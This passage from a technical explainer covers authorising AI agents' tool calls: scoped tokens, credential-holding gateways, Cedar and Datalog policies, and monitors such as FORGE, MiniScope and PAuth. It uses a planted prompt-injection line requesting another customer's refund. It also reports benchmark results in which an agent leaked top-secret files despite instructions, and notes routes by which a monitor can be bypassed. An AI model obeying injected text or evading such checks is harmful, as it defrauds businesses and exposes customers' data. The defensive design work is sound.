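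All this is optional and covers only HTTP. A local tool server that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings passed to it when it starts. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the six authorisation changes in the latest version as clarifications of established OAuth practice, with no fundamentally new concepts.

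A token can pass all of these checks and still be too broad. Suppose the support agent has an unexpired token for the refund server with the scope `refunds:write`. The token is valid for the $60 refund on order 882, but also for the $240 refund on order 913 requested in the planted line. The scope specifies the kind of operation, but not the order, customer or amount. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance lists relying on scopes without further authorisation checks at the server as a common mistake, and Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation layer sets no policy for individual tools or arguments.

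OAuth does have an extension for finer requests, called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). The client describes the access it wants as structured data, and the authorisation server can attach the approved details to the token. For the refund it might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "shop_refund",
    "actions": ["refund"],
    "identifier": "order-882",
    "max_amount": "60.00"
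  }]
}
```

The standard requires `type` and provides common fields such as `actions` and `identifier`. The shop would define `shop_refund` and `max_amount` itself, and its gateway would have to check every call against them. MCP's authorisation specification doesn't list this extension among the standards it builds on, so the shop would have to support it separately. The token above would also allow two refunds of $60 unless something recorded the first.

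Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, goes further with a signed pass that approves one exact request and works once. Just before the request goes out, trusted code rebuilds it, and a gate compares it with the pass and marks the pass as used. Wang tested this on 4,800 uploads to cloud storage. When the pass was ready in advance, 95% of final checks finished within about 10 or 11 milliseconds, compared with 25 to 334 milliseconds when the system requested approval at the last moment. But the whole process took longer on average. With one upload at a time, it took 4.3 seconds with advance passes and 0.05 seconds without, mostly because approved uploads waited for the rest of their batch. An advance pass could suit a scheduled upload, but the support agent only decides on a refund after reading the ticket. Single use also depends on shared records, since two separate databases could each accept a copy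 of the same pass.

A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. Silverlock calls for the token to expire no later than the task, and to work only with a key that the host holds. DPoP, an OAuth standard for tying a token to a key, signs the request's method and address but not its body, so the same signature would be valid for a refund of $60 or $600. The host must therefore send exactly the request that the check approved. If its permissions are too broad, even a ten-minute token could let an agent issue hundreds of refunds.

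### Delegation that only shrinks

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, its token should identify both of them. If an employee asks the support agent to deal with a ticket, for example, the token should show that the agent is acting with the employee's authority. OAuth's token exchange standard supports this. A program presents one token to the authorisation server and receives another, which can be limited to fewer services or scopes. The new token's `act` claim names the current actor, and nested `act` claims can record earlier actors if the agent passes work to a second agent.

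Permissions should stay the same or shrink at each handover. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may request something the operator forbids, and that an operator may offer tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use. The agent should have only the permissions that both allow. In Silverlock's design, a run's permissions are the overlap between an approved template for the task, the authority of whoever started it and the authority of the agent service. Suppose the employee can refund up to $500, the agent service up to $100, and the task covers only order 882, which cost $60. The run can refund only that order, up to $60. If the support agent hands the email to a second agent, the second agent should get no refund permission.

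Token exchange does not guarantee that the new token is no wider than the original. The authorisation server's own policy decides what the new token permits, so a badly configured server could issue a wider one. MCP's way of adding permissions can also widen a token during a run. When a server asks for another scope, the client should request it along with all the scopes it requested before. If the server's first refusal names no scope, the client falls back to requesting every scope that the server advertises. Silverlock would allow additions only within the limit set at the start of the task. The authorisation server has to enforce that limit, because the client is part of the agent's host.

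Usually no employee is involved when a support ticket arrives, so the agent acts under its own identity and on the shop's authority. The ticket determines which customer the agent can serve. Whatever the ticket says, the customer can't delegate authority over the shop's refunds, because the customer has none. How to derive permissions from a task comes up again when the shop narrows its policy.

### Keeping the backend credential away from the agent

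The payment service checks only the credential, so if the agent's host has the shop's payment key, any request that can leave the host unchecked can issue a refund. The key could also leak through a log, a crash report or the model's own output. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service that receives them.

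The shop can instead keep the payment key in the gateway. The agent's token works only for the gateway, which checks the call and then makes its own request to the payment service with the key. MCP likewise forbids a tool server from passing the client's token on to another service and requires it to use a separate token issued for that service. If the agent found another route to the payment service, it would have no usable credential there, so that route would fail closed, like the unwrapped tool on Khan's isolated network.

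Keeping the credential in a gateway only works if the agent can't access the gateway's files or memory. Local tool servers are risky because they take credentials from their environment and normally run with the same privileges as the client that started them. An agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read the credential. The gateway should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate account that the agent's programs cannot access.

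### When the check cannot answer

The decision point will eventually crash or lose its connection. The enforcement point then has to either refuse every call or let every call through, and both options have drawbacks.

If the shop's gateway fails open, the agent can use the shop's whole refund authority on any ticket it handles during the outage. An attacker who can overload the decision point can also choose when the outage happens. If the gateway fails closed, customers wait for their money. A delayed $60 refund is easier to put right than a fraudulent one, so failing closed is the better choice for the shop. The choice is less obvious for an agent that alerts an engineer when a machine overheats. A missed alert could do more harm than an unauthorised one, so the operator might let that single tool run without a decision during an outage and record each use.

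Failing closed blocks more legitimate calls when the check is unreliable. Son's gateway sends every tool call to a language model, and if the model is unavailable, the gateway refuses all tool calls. The model handles one call at a time, taking about 358 milliseconds with the default model, which limits the gateway to about 2.8 calls a second. The other checks and the audit record add only 11.3 microseconds. If the shop uses a model to judge the wording of emails, it should not make `get_order` depend on that model, so that an outage doesn't also stop the agent looking up orders.

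Khan tested what happens when the gate is missing or someone kills it partway through a session. In both cases, the tools did not run. After a restart, the gate still blocked attempts to repeat an action it had released before the crash. However, if part of the gate's log is damaged, the gate may not start until an operator repairs it. An action awaiting approval can also wait forever if nobody responds, so Khan added a timer that rejects it after a deadline.

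The shop could make outages rarer by keeping a copy of the policy in the gateway, which could then make decisions without contacting a central server. But the gateway might keep allowing an action for a few minutes after the shop had withdrawn permission. It would also still need the order's price and owner from the database, and should refuse the refund if the database is down.

A timeout after the gateway has sent a refund is harder to handle, because the payment may have gone through. Refusing the call doesn't undo the payment, and retrying could refund the customer twice. Khan's gate gives each intended action a fixed name, such as one built from the order number, and refuses a second request under that name. The shop could build the name from the ticket and the order, and have a person check the payment record before anyone retries.

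### Where the shop puts its check

The shop should put the main check in a gateway that runs on its own machine, with all four tools behind it as HTTP servers. The gateway can apply every limit that depends on a call's arguments and the shop's records, and keep the payment key out of the agent's reach. Each run gets a token that lasts ten minutes, works only at the gateway and identifies the agent, the ticket and the customer. The ticket system requests that token, so neither the model nor the agent's host chooses the customer. The authorisation server refuses any request to widen the token's scope.

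A firewall should limit the agent's machine to two destinations, the gateway and the model provider. This blocks direct connections to the payment service and to any other server where a planted instruction might lead the agent to send customer data.

The shop's payment records system should enforce the limit on total refunds, because refunds issued by staff count towards the same total. The gateway can check the limit first so that the agent gets a quick refusal, provided tests show the two checks agree.

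The shop can leave out a kernel control for now because the agent has no tool for running programs and its machine holds no payment key. If the shop later lets the agent run code, it should revisit that decision, since the agent would then have many more ways to act without a tool call.

If the gateway can't reach a decision, it should refuse the call and send the ticket to a member of staff, who can issue the refund from their own account. The same applies to calls that read orders, because the shop can't undo the disclosure of another customer's details.

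This arrangement makes the gateway the most valuable target, and the gateway could now become the confused deputy instead of the agent. The shop should keep the gateway's code short and request a payment key that can issue refunds but can't make other payments.

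## Writing the policy as rules over tool calls

The shop's gateway holds the payment key and receives every tool call, so it needs a policy that specifies which calls to let through. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) argues against writing access rules as `if` statements in the program that enforces them, which here is the gateway, because one dropped `not` can give the wrong person access and an auditor has to read the code to find the rules. The paper presents Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing the rules separately.

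### The refund rule in Cedar

A Cedar request has four parts: the principal making it, the action, the resource that the action affects, and the context, a record of other facts such as the tool's arguments. Each rule starts with `permit` or `forbid`. The brackets after that word limit the principals, actions and resources the rule covers, and any further conditions follow. The shop's refund policy has one rule of each kind:

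```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.customer == principal.ticket_customer &&
  context.amount <= resource.price &&
  context.amount <= 10000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when { resource.disputed };
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit (` | A request that meets everything below may go ahead, unless a `forbid` rule also applies |
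| `principal == Agent::"support-agent"` | Only the support agent gets this permission |
| `action == Action::"issue_refund"` | The rule covers refunds and no other tool |
| `resource is Order` | The refund must be against an order, but so far any order will do |
| `resource.customer == principal.ticket_customer` | The order must belong to the customer who sent the ticket |
| `context.amount <= resource.price` | The refund can't exceed the order's price |
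| `context.amount <= 10000` | The refund can't exceed $100 |
| `forbid (principal, ...` | This rule blocks refunds by any principal, including staff software that uses the same policy |
| `when { resource.disputed }` | It applies if the customer has disputed the payment with their bank |

`&&` means "and". The amounts are in whole cents because, according to AWS, Cedar doesn't support floating-point numbers. The shop needs the `forbid` rule because a bank may already be returning the money for a disputed payment, and a refund would then pay the customer twice.

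Cedar evaluates the rules and combines the results as follows:

1. If any `forbid` rule is true, the decision is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule is true, the decision is allow.
3. Otherwise, the decision is deny.

The last step is default deny, so each of the other three tools needs its own `permit` rule. The rule for `get_order` would contain only the ownership condition. If the shop adds a fifth tool and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool.

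According to Cedar's documentation, people can read a `forbid` rule on its own because no `permit` rule can override it. If the shop later gives a second agent permission to refund up to $500, that agent still can't refund a disputed order. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) proves both properties for a formal model of the language.

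### Three calls by hand

Suppose customer 17 has three orders, and the agent proposes a full refund on each while it handles that customer's ticket.

| Call | Disputed? | `permit` rule | `forbid` rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 on order 882, price $60 | No | True | False | Allow |
| $110 on order 895, price $110 | No | False | False | Deny |
| $40 on order 871, price $40 | Yes | True | True | Deny |

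The refund on order 882 meets all three conditions of the `permit` rule, because the customer numbers match, 6000 is at most 6000, and 6000 is at most 10000. The refund on order 895 meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because 11000 is more than 10000. No other rule permits it, so the default applies. The refund on order 871 meets all three conditions, but the `forbid` rule overrides the permission. The $240 refund on order 913 from the planted line would fail the first condition, because that order belongs to customer 52.

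Cedar's response also lists the rules that determined the decision. The list is empty for order 895 and contains the `forbid` rule for order 871, so the gateway can give the agent a useful reason for each refusal.

The refund on order 882 equals the price, so writing `<` instead of `<=` would block it. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains this mistake. The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the rule has `< 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500.

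### From a raw call to a typed request

The model's call contains much less than the policy needs:

```json
{ "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "882", "amount": 60.00 } }
```

A connector is the code that turns this raw call into the typed action, resource and fields that the policy refers to. The shop's connector would work as follows:

1. Match the tool's name to a known action, and refuse the call if there is no match.
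2. Check that the arguments have the expected names and types, and that the amount is above zero. A refund of minus $60 would meet all three conditions in the `permit` rule.
3. Convert the amount to 6000 cents.
4. Look up order 882 in the shop's database and add its customer, price and dispute status.
5. Take the agent's identity and the ticket's customer from the run's token.

AWS's gateway for agents does part of this automatically. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, it turns each MCP tool into an action and maps the argument types, so an integer in the tool's description becomes an integer in Cedar. But the resource is always the gateway, and the only context a rule can read is the tool's arguments. A rule could cap refunds at $100, but it couldn't look up the price of an order. Adding the price to the tool's arguments would let the model choose it. The shop therefore has to write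 its own connector, which adds code to the component it most wants to keep short.

Mistakes in the connector can disable a rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer renames the database column `disputed`, and the connector stops supplying that field. The `forbid` rule then causes an error when it tries to read the missing field, and Cedar ignores rules that cause errors. The `permit` rule is still true, so the $40 refund on disputed order 871 goes through. If `price` went missing instead, Cedar would ignore the `permit` rule and every refund would fail. Customers would soon report failed refunds, but they are less likely to report being paid twice.

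Cedar's designers decided against denying every request that causes an error, because adding one faulty rule to 100 working ones might make an application suddenly refuse everything. Cedar's response lists the errors, so each application's developers can choose how to handle them. The shop should refuse any refund whose evaluation causes an error, as it does when the gateway can't reach a decision.

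The shop can catch some of these mistakes earlier with a schema, a list of the types, fields and actions that exist. Cedar's validator checks the rules against the schema and reports misspelt fields and comparisons between the wrong types. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that the guarantee against type errors holds only if the requests also conform to the schema. The connector should therefore check the data for every call against the schema.

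A developer might also make `disputed` optional and write `resource has disputed && resource.disputed`. That avoids the error but still lets the refund through when the field is missing. A safer version of the condition is:

```cedar
unless { resource has disputed && !resource.disputed };
```

This forbids the refund unless the record has the field and the field is false.

Some wrong mappings cause no error. If the connector forgot to convert dollars to cents, the policy would compare an amount in dollars with a price in cents, and the agent could refund $6,000 on a $60 order. The validator would accept this because both numbers are integers. Or the connector might fill in `ticket_customer` from the order record instead of the token. The ownership condition would then compare the order's customer with itself, so it would always be true.

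### Shell, SQL and browser tools

`issue_refund` is easy to type because it does one thing and has two arguments. A tool that runs shell commands or SQL database queries usually takes a single string that contains the whole action. A rule that blocks the download program `curl` does not stop a line of Python that opens the same connection. A rule that requires a query to contain `customer = 17` would accept `customer = 17 OR 1 = 1`, which returns every customer's orders.

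Browser agents have a similar problem, because their tools click and type. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle. A click on a button might issue a refund today and do something else after the page changes. Checking at a lower level doesn't show what an action means either. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, note that a record of a program's requests to the operating system will show a network connection, but not whether the connection is a normal request or data theft.

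The simplest remedy is a narrower tool. If the agent needs order records, the shop can give it `get_order` instead of a general SQL tool. But the agent then can't answer questions that no tool covers, such as how many kettles from one batch came back broken.

A connector can keep more flexibility by parsing each query into a syntax tree and accepting only a single read from named tables. However, it has to interpret the query exactly as the database does, and a query that appears only to read can call a function that writes. Running the query under a database account that can read only customer 17's rows is safer, because adding `OR 1 = 1` then returns no other customer's rows.

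AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a small scripting language with no built-in access to the machine. A script can reach files or processes only through operations that the runtime provides, and the runtime checks each operation against a Cedar policy. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a counterpart for browsers that checks the HTTP messages an agent's clicks produce. ceLLMate depends on website developers to supply information about what their sites' messages mean.

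A sandbox limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, and it doesn't need to parse the command. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for the rules of its agent sandbox, OpenShell. But a sandbox, like the network and kernel checks, can't limit a refund to the order's price, so the shop's agent should keep its four narrow tools.

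### Cedar, Rego and Datalog

Cedar is one of several languages the shop could use. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, uses a language called Rego. Rego builds on Datalog, a logic language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. Leaving out the agent's identity and the `forbid` rule, the refund rule in Rego looks like this:

```rego
default allow := false

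allow if {
  input.action == "issue_refund"
  input.order.customer == input.ticket_customer
  input.amount <= input.order.price
  input.amount <= 10000
}
```

In Datalog, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Allow(a) :- Refund(a, order, amount), TicketCustomer(a, c),
            OrderCustomer(order, c), OrderPrice(order, price),
            amount <= price, amount <= 10000.
```

The variable `c` appears twice, so both customers must be the same. For a rule about one call, the choice of language makes little difference to what the shop can express. It matters more for complicated rules, mistakes and analysis.

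| | Cedar | Rego | Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule can express | Conditions on one request and the data supplied with it, including membership of nested groups | Conditions on any structured data, with iteration over lists and many built-in functions | Relations between facts, including recursive ones |
| Effect of a missing field | The rule causes an error and drops out | The condition has no value, so the rule produces no result | The missing fact counts as false |
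| Automated analysis | Exact comparison of any two policies | No comparable general method | Useful checks, but not always complete for recursive rules |

In all three languages, missing data usually makes a permission fail closed and a prohibition fail open. Open Policy Agent's *Type Checking* gives an example of a rule that reports software images from untrusted sources, but has `kinds` where it should have `kind`. The input contained two forbidden images, but the rule returned an empty list, the same result as for a clean input. OPA can catch this misspelling by checking the rule against a schema. A prohibition that depends on something being absent fails closed instead. For example, if a rule denies a call unless there is a record of approval, losing the record blocks the call.

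Cedar can't express everything Rego and Datalog can, because Cutler and colleagues left out general loops to make exact analysis possible. A tool can translate two Cedar policies into logical formulas and either find a request that one allows and the other denies or prove that no such request exists. Cutler and colleagues report that no earlier authorisation language had a translation that was always correct, complete and decidable. Raman gives the ability to compare policies in this way as one of NVIDIA's reasons for choosing Cedar.

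Cedar was also 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, although Cedar's own developers ran the tests. Speed matters little to the shop, because its agent spends far longer waiting for the model than for policy checks. A better reason to choose Cedar is that the shop can check exactly what a change to the refund policy does.

### Two refunds on one order

If the agent refunds $60 on order 882 and then does it again, the policy permits both calls. A Cedar decision depends only on the request and the data supplied with it, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. The policy can block the second refund only if that data includes a record of the first.

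The shop can supply that history as data. The connector adds a field for the total already refunded on the order, and the `permit` rule gets one more condition:

```cedar
resource.refunded + context.amount <= resource.price
```

For the first refund, 0 plus 6000 is at most 6000, so the condition is true. For the second, 6000 plus 6000 is 12000, which is over the limit, so the gateway refuses. The total must come from the payment records, and the shop still has to record each refund before it checks the next one. Because the history is in a field, this is still an ordinary Cedar rule, and the analysis tools still work on it. The agent framework Strands does something similar. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* includes the number of calls so far among the facts a rule can read.

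A running total can't express every rule about the past. For instance, the shop might want to allow a refund only if a manager approved the same order within the last hour. In 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for such rules. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of permitting a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the previous hour. Other rules can count earlier calls or add up their amounts.

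These rules need careful writing because an agent can make several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers stops the third. But counting requests is wrong for a rule that imposes a one-minute wait between transfers. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the current request would match its own record, so the tool would never run.

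AWS also stores the history separately for each session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A caller can reset a limit by starting a new session, so AWS says such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. Even with honest session IDs, two tickets about order 882 would be two sessions, and each could get a $60 refund. The maximum window is 24 hours, so a refund from last week would not count towards the limit either. The shop should therefore store the total with the order. The exact analysis available for plain Cedar also does not work for Dogwood's history rules, which is another reason to use a stored total where one is enough.

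Rules about combinations of different tools also need a history of earlier calls. Ravindran and Deochake built 20 test scenarios, some of which combined individually reasonable actions into a harmful sequence, such as reading credentials and then contacting an outside service. Their full set of rules classified all 20 correctly. The results got substantially worse when they removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched its stated purpose.

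### Rules about what influenced a call

The order of calls still doesn't show which information led to an action. In a system with several agents, an approval might come before a payment but concern something else entirely. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that tracks these dependencies and checks them against Datalog rules. One of its policies blocks an email to an outsider if untrusted text influenced the email and the email may contain secrets. Simplified, part of it looks like this:

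```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Tainted(earlier).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The second line is recursive, so an email counts as tainted if it depends on a summary that depends on a file from outside. Two more rules define `HasSecret` in the same way. Cedar has no general way to follow dependency chains of unknown length, apart from its built-in group membership.

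FORGE handles each action in these steps:

1. Code inserted into the agent's program records every message, tool call and result.
2. A separate service adds these events to a graph, with a link from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A model's output depends on every message the model had in its context.
3. When the agent attempts an action, the inserted code holds it back. The monitor waits until the graph is up to date and collects facts about the action, the caller's identity and the history.
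4. A Datalog engine evaluates the rules. A denial overrides a permission, and if the rules produce neither, the operator's default applies.
5. The monitor releases the action or returns an explanation of the refusal to the agent.

The formal guarantee is that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This assumes that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and that the facts it receives are accurate. The policy must also express its author's intent and must not permit actions that could tamper with the monitor. The interception assumption is demanding because it depends on code inside the agent's program. FORGE doesn't cover an agent that opens a raw network connection instead of using one of the instrumented libraries.

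In one test of FORGE, an agent with a written instruction not to leak data sent top-secret files to an attacker in all five trials, but in none when FORGE enforced a policy. In a medical research system with five agents, 15 trials without FORGE produced 40 unauthorised queries to a US drug database. With FORGE there were none, because the agents obtained approval after the monitor refused them. The system answered correctly in all 15 trials with and without FORGE, but the average run took 67 seconds with FORGE, up from 59.

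FORGE's effect on ordinary customer service was more mixed. The researchers translated the written rules of an airline and a shop from the τ²-Bench benchmark into Datalog and ran three models on its tasks. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks. Some of the airline rules depended on the reason a customer gave for cancelling, and FORGE's guarantee for those rules holds only if software extracts the right reason from the conversation.

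A test on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, shows how much useful work different rules can block. All four agent versions in the table used a simple defence included with the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
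| A model picks the permitted tools from the request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential actions after any untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checking each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The benchmark counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful call. Excluding those, 0.3% and 0.2% of attacks succeeded under the two FORGE policies. These remaining successes were in the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. The agent used GPT-4o, an old model, so a current one would probably have a different baseline attack success rate. The gap between the two FORGE policies is more informative. Almost any useful task involves reading something untrusted, so a rule that treats everything afterwards as suspect will stop a lot of legitimate work.

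The email rule above would cause this problem for the shop. Every confirmation depends on a customer's ticket, which is untrusted, and on an order record, which is private. If the shop marked the ticket as untrusted and the record as private, the rule would block every email the agent tried to send. The existing rule about the recipient's address suits the support agent better.

### What a monitor cannot enforce

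More history does not let a monitor enforce every rule. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program run and halts it before a violation. The answer is that every such policy must be a safety property, a rule that nothing bad ever happens. Write P(σ) for "the policy accepts the run σ", where a run is a sequence of actions. An enforceable policy has to meet three conditions:

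- A system complies if and only if P(σ) is true for every run σ it can produce. The monitor has only the current run in front of it, so it must be possible to judge each run on its own.
- If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is also false for every continuation of τ. The monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that later actions will make up for it.
- If P(σ) is false for a run σ, it is already false for some finite beginning of σ. Otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could step in.

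The limit on total refunds meets all three conditions. Once the agent has refunded $120 on a $60 order, nothing it does later can make the run acceptable, and the violation occurs exactly at the second refund. Basin et al. (2012) also classify access rules that depend on history as safety properties. For a safety property to be enforceable, the monitor must also be able to compute whether the next action breaks the rule, a constraint that Amer and colleagues studied.

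Schneider's result excludes liveness properties, which are rules that something good must eventually happen, such as "Every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund." No finite run breaks this rule, because the refund could still come later. A monitor that can only stop actions also can't make the agent issue the refund.

A monitor also can't enforce rules that compare different runs. Suppose the shop wants the agent's email to customer 17 to be the same whatever the other customers' records contain. The monitor can't tell from one email whether the agent followed this rule, because checking it requires a second run with different records. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as blocking any email that may depend on another customer's record. That rule is a safety property, but it also blocks emails in which the other record made no difference.

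The shop's gateway can do a little more than Schneider's monitor, because it can refuse one call and let the agent continue. Researchers have since proved that monitors able to suppress or insert actions can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. To ensure customers eventually get an answer, the shop needs software that takes an action of its own.

Setting a deadline helps, because the rule "every ticket gets an answer within five days" is broken at a definite time. But Basin et al. distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and it can only observe the fifth day passing. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to extend Dogwood with rules about what must eventually happen. Refusing tool calls will not be enough to enforce them. For the five-day rule, the shop could schedule a job that finds tickets still unanswered on the fourth day and assigns them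 to a member of staff.

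## Narrowing permissions to the task

The shop's refund rule applies only to the ticket's customer, so it is narrower than a fixed role, which would cover every customer. The rule is still wider than the task. The ticket is about a $60 kettle in order 882, but the rule would also permit a $100 refund on order 895, which nobody complained about.

Wide permissions like these are common. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined nine links from ChatGPT and Claude to outside services and found that six requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail link, for example, had tools only for reading emails but requested permission to change and delete them.

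A lower general cap doesn't fix this. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a $500 spending limit shouldn't let an agent pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100.

### Sources of a smaller permission set

| Source | Who or what sets the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Template approved in advance | People, before any task arrives | Doesn't cover tasks nobody foresaw |
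| Values from trusted records | Software, when the run starts | Fails if untrusted text can change the records |
| Approval of a proposed scope | The user, during the task | Users get tired and approve too much |
| Generation by a model | A model, from the request | The model can make mistakes or be misled |

Templates and trusted records work well together. The shop could approve one template for refund tickets, with blanks for the customer and the order, and have the ticket system fill in both. The refund rule then needs one more condition:

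```cedar
resource == principal.ticket_order
```

The order number has to come from a trusted source, such as a list of the customer's own orders on the shop's website. When the customer picks an order from that list, the ticket system can store the number directly, so a model doesn't have to find it in a typed message that could contain anything. The customer could still pick the wrong order, but only from their own orders.

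*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) makes this a formal requirement. An agent can't see a risky tool until certain facts are recorded, such as `recipient_confirmed` for sending an email. Only a trusted step, such as a user's confirmation or a check of verified data, may set these facts. In the paper's tests, this stopped planted instructions from triggering high-risk tools that the agent had no authority to use. The defence failed when planted text could set the facts itself. The design also doesn't check a tool's arguments once the tool is available, so the shop would still need its limit on the amount.

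### Asking the user to approve a scope

A personal assistant gets requests too varied for templates. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, asks the user instead:

1. The agent turns the request into a plan that lists the tool calls it expects to make.
2. A solver finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers those calls.
3. If the agent doesn't have those scopes yet, the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
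4. A separate program holds the user's credentials. It checks each call against the approved scopes and attaches the credential only if the call is covered.

If the agent changes its plan, MiniScope repeats these steps. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for full access to Gmail and can refuse it.

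The second step is harder than it looks because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way. MiniScope gives each scope *v* a cost, which is the number of methods it unlocks, and sets *x*ᵥ to 1 if it selects the scope and 0 if not. It then solves:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, so that at least one selected scope covers each planned call.

Suppose a plan has two calls. One scope covers both but unlocks 30 methods, while two narrower scopes cover one call each and unlock four and six methods. The solver picks the two narrower scopes because they unlock 10 methods in total instead of 30.

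This cost treats deleting an email as no worse than reading one, although a developer could substitute a different cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether the lowest-cost set is unique. If two sets tie, the calculation doesn't favour the safer one.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications, and also had language models choose the scopes from the same plans. Three leading models of the time matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time. However, the solver minimises permissions for the plan it receives, which is written by an untrusted model.

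In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The simulation doesn't show how carefully real people would read the confirmation prompts. MiniScope also puts no limits on arguments, so once a user has allowed the agent to send email, the agent can send it to anyone.

### Treating the task itself as the permission

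PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, does limit arguments. The user signs the text of the task, and each service works out for itself which calls the task implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

1. PAuth sends the signed text to both banks. Each bank's own model translates it into a short program in a restricted language.
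2. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines each expected call. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records the value and how Citi produced it.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 / 4 = 300 and makes the transfer.

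If the agent asks for $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user.

In one test task, the user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend" without naming the friend. The bank's rule takes the recipient from the bank's signed record of the incoming payment, so the agent can't choose who gets the money.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. When the tasks spelled out every detail, all 100 ran without further approval. In their original wording, 71 did. The other 29 left something open, such as which channels a new colleague needed to join. PAuth referred all 634 departing calls to the user, who could still approve them.

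PAuth relies on each service's model translating the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistake will nearly always block too much, because a wrong rule would match an attacker's call only by coincidence. This is convincing for a wrong amount or recipient, but less so for a missing condition. If Chase's model left out "if the balance is over $1,000", Chase would accept the payment at any balance. Two of the researchers inspected the rules for all 100 tasks and found no such errors, but most of the tasks were clear and self-contained.

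| | MiniScope | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Where the scope comes from | The agent's plan | The user's signed text, translated by each service |
| What it limits | Groups of methods | The exact call, including its arguments |
| What the user does | Approves scopes | Signs the task and decides on any call outside it |
| What the researchers measured | How often models chose the smallest scopes, added delay, simulated confirmations | Tasks that ran without extra approval, departing calls stopped |
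| What has to change | A program between the agent and the services | The services themselves, or a trusted proxy in front of them |

Neither system suits the shop's tickets. Both rely on a user who has authority over the accounts involved, which the shop's customers lack.

### Progent: a model writes the policy

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model write a new policy for each task, while ordinary code enforces it. A Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and can specify a fallback for a blocked call. For the shop, two rules might look like this:

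```
allow get_order when { order_id == 882 }

allow issue_refund when { order_id == 882 and amount <= 60 },
  fallback return "Only order 882, up to $60"
```

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. They can use only the call's arguments, so the second rule has to contain the price as a number. As in Cedar, prohibitions override permissions and the default is to refuse. The fallback can return a message to the agent, ask the user or end the run.

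The paper's main example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. Progent handles it as follows:

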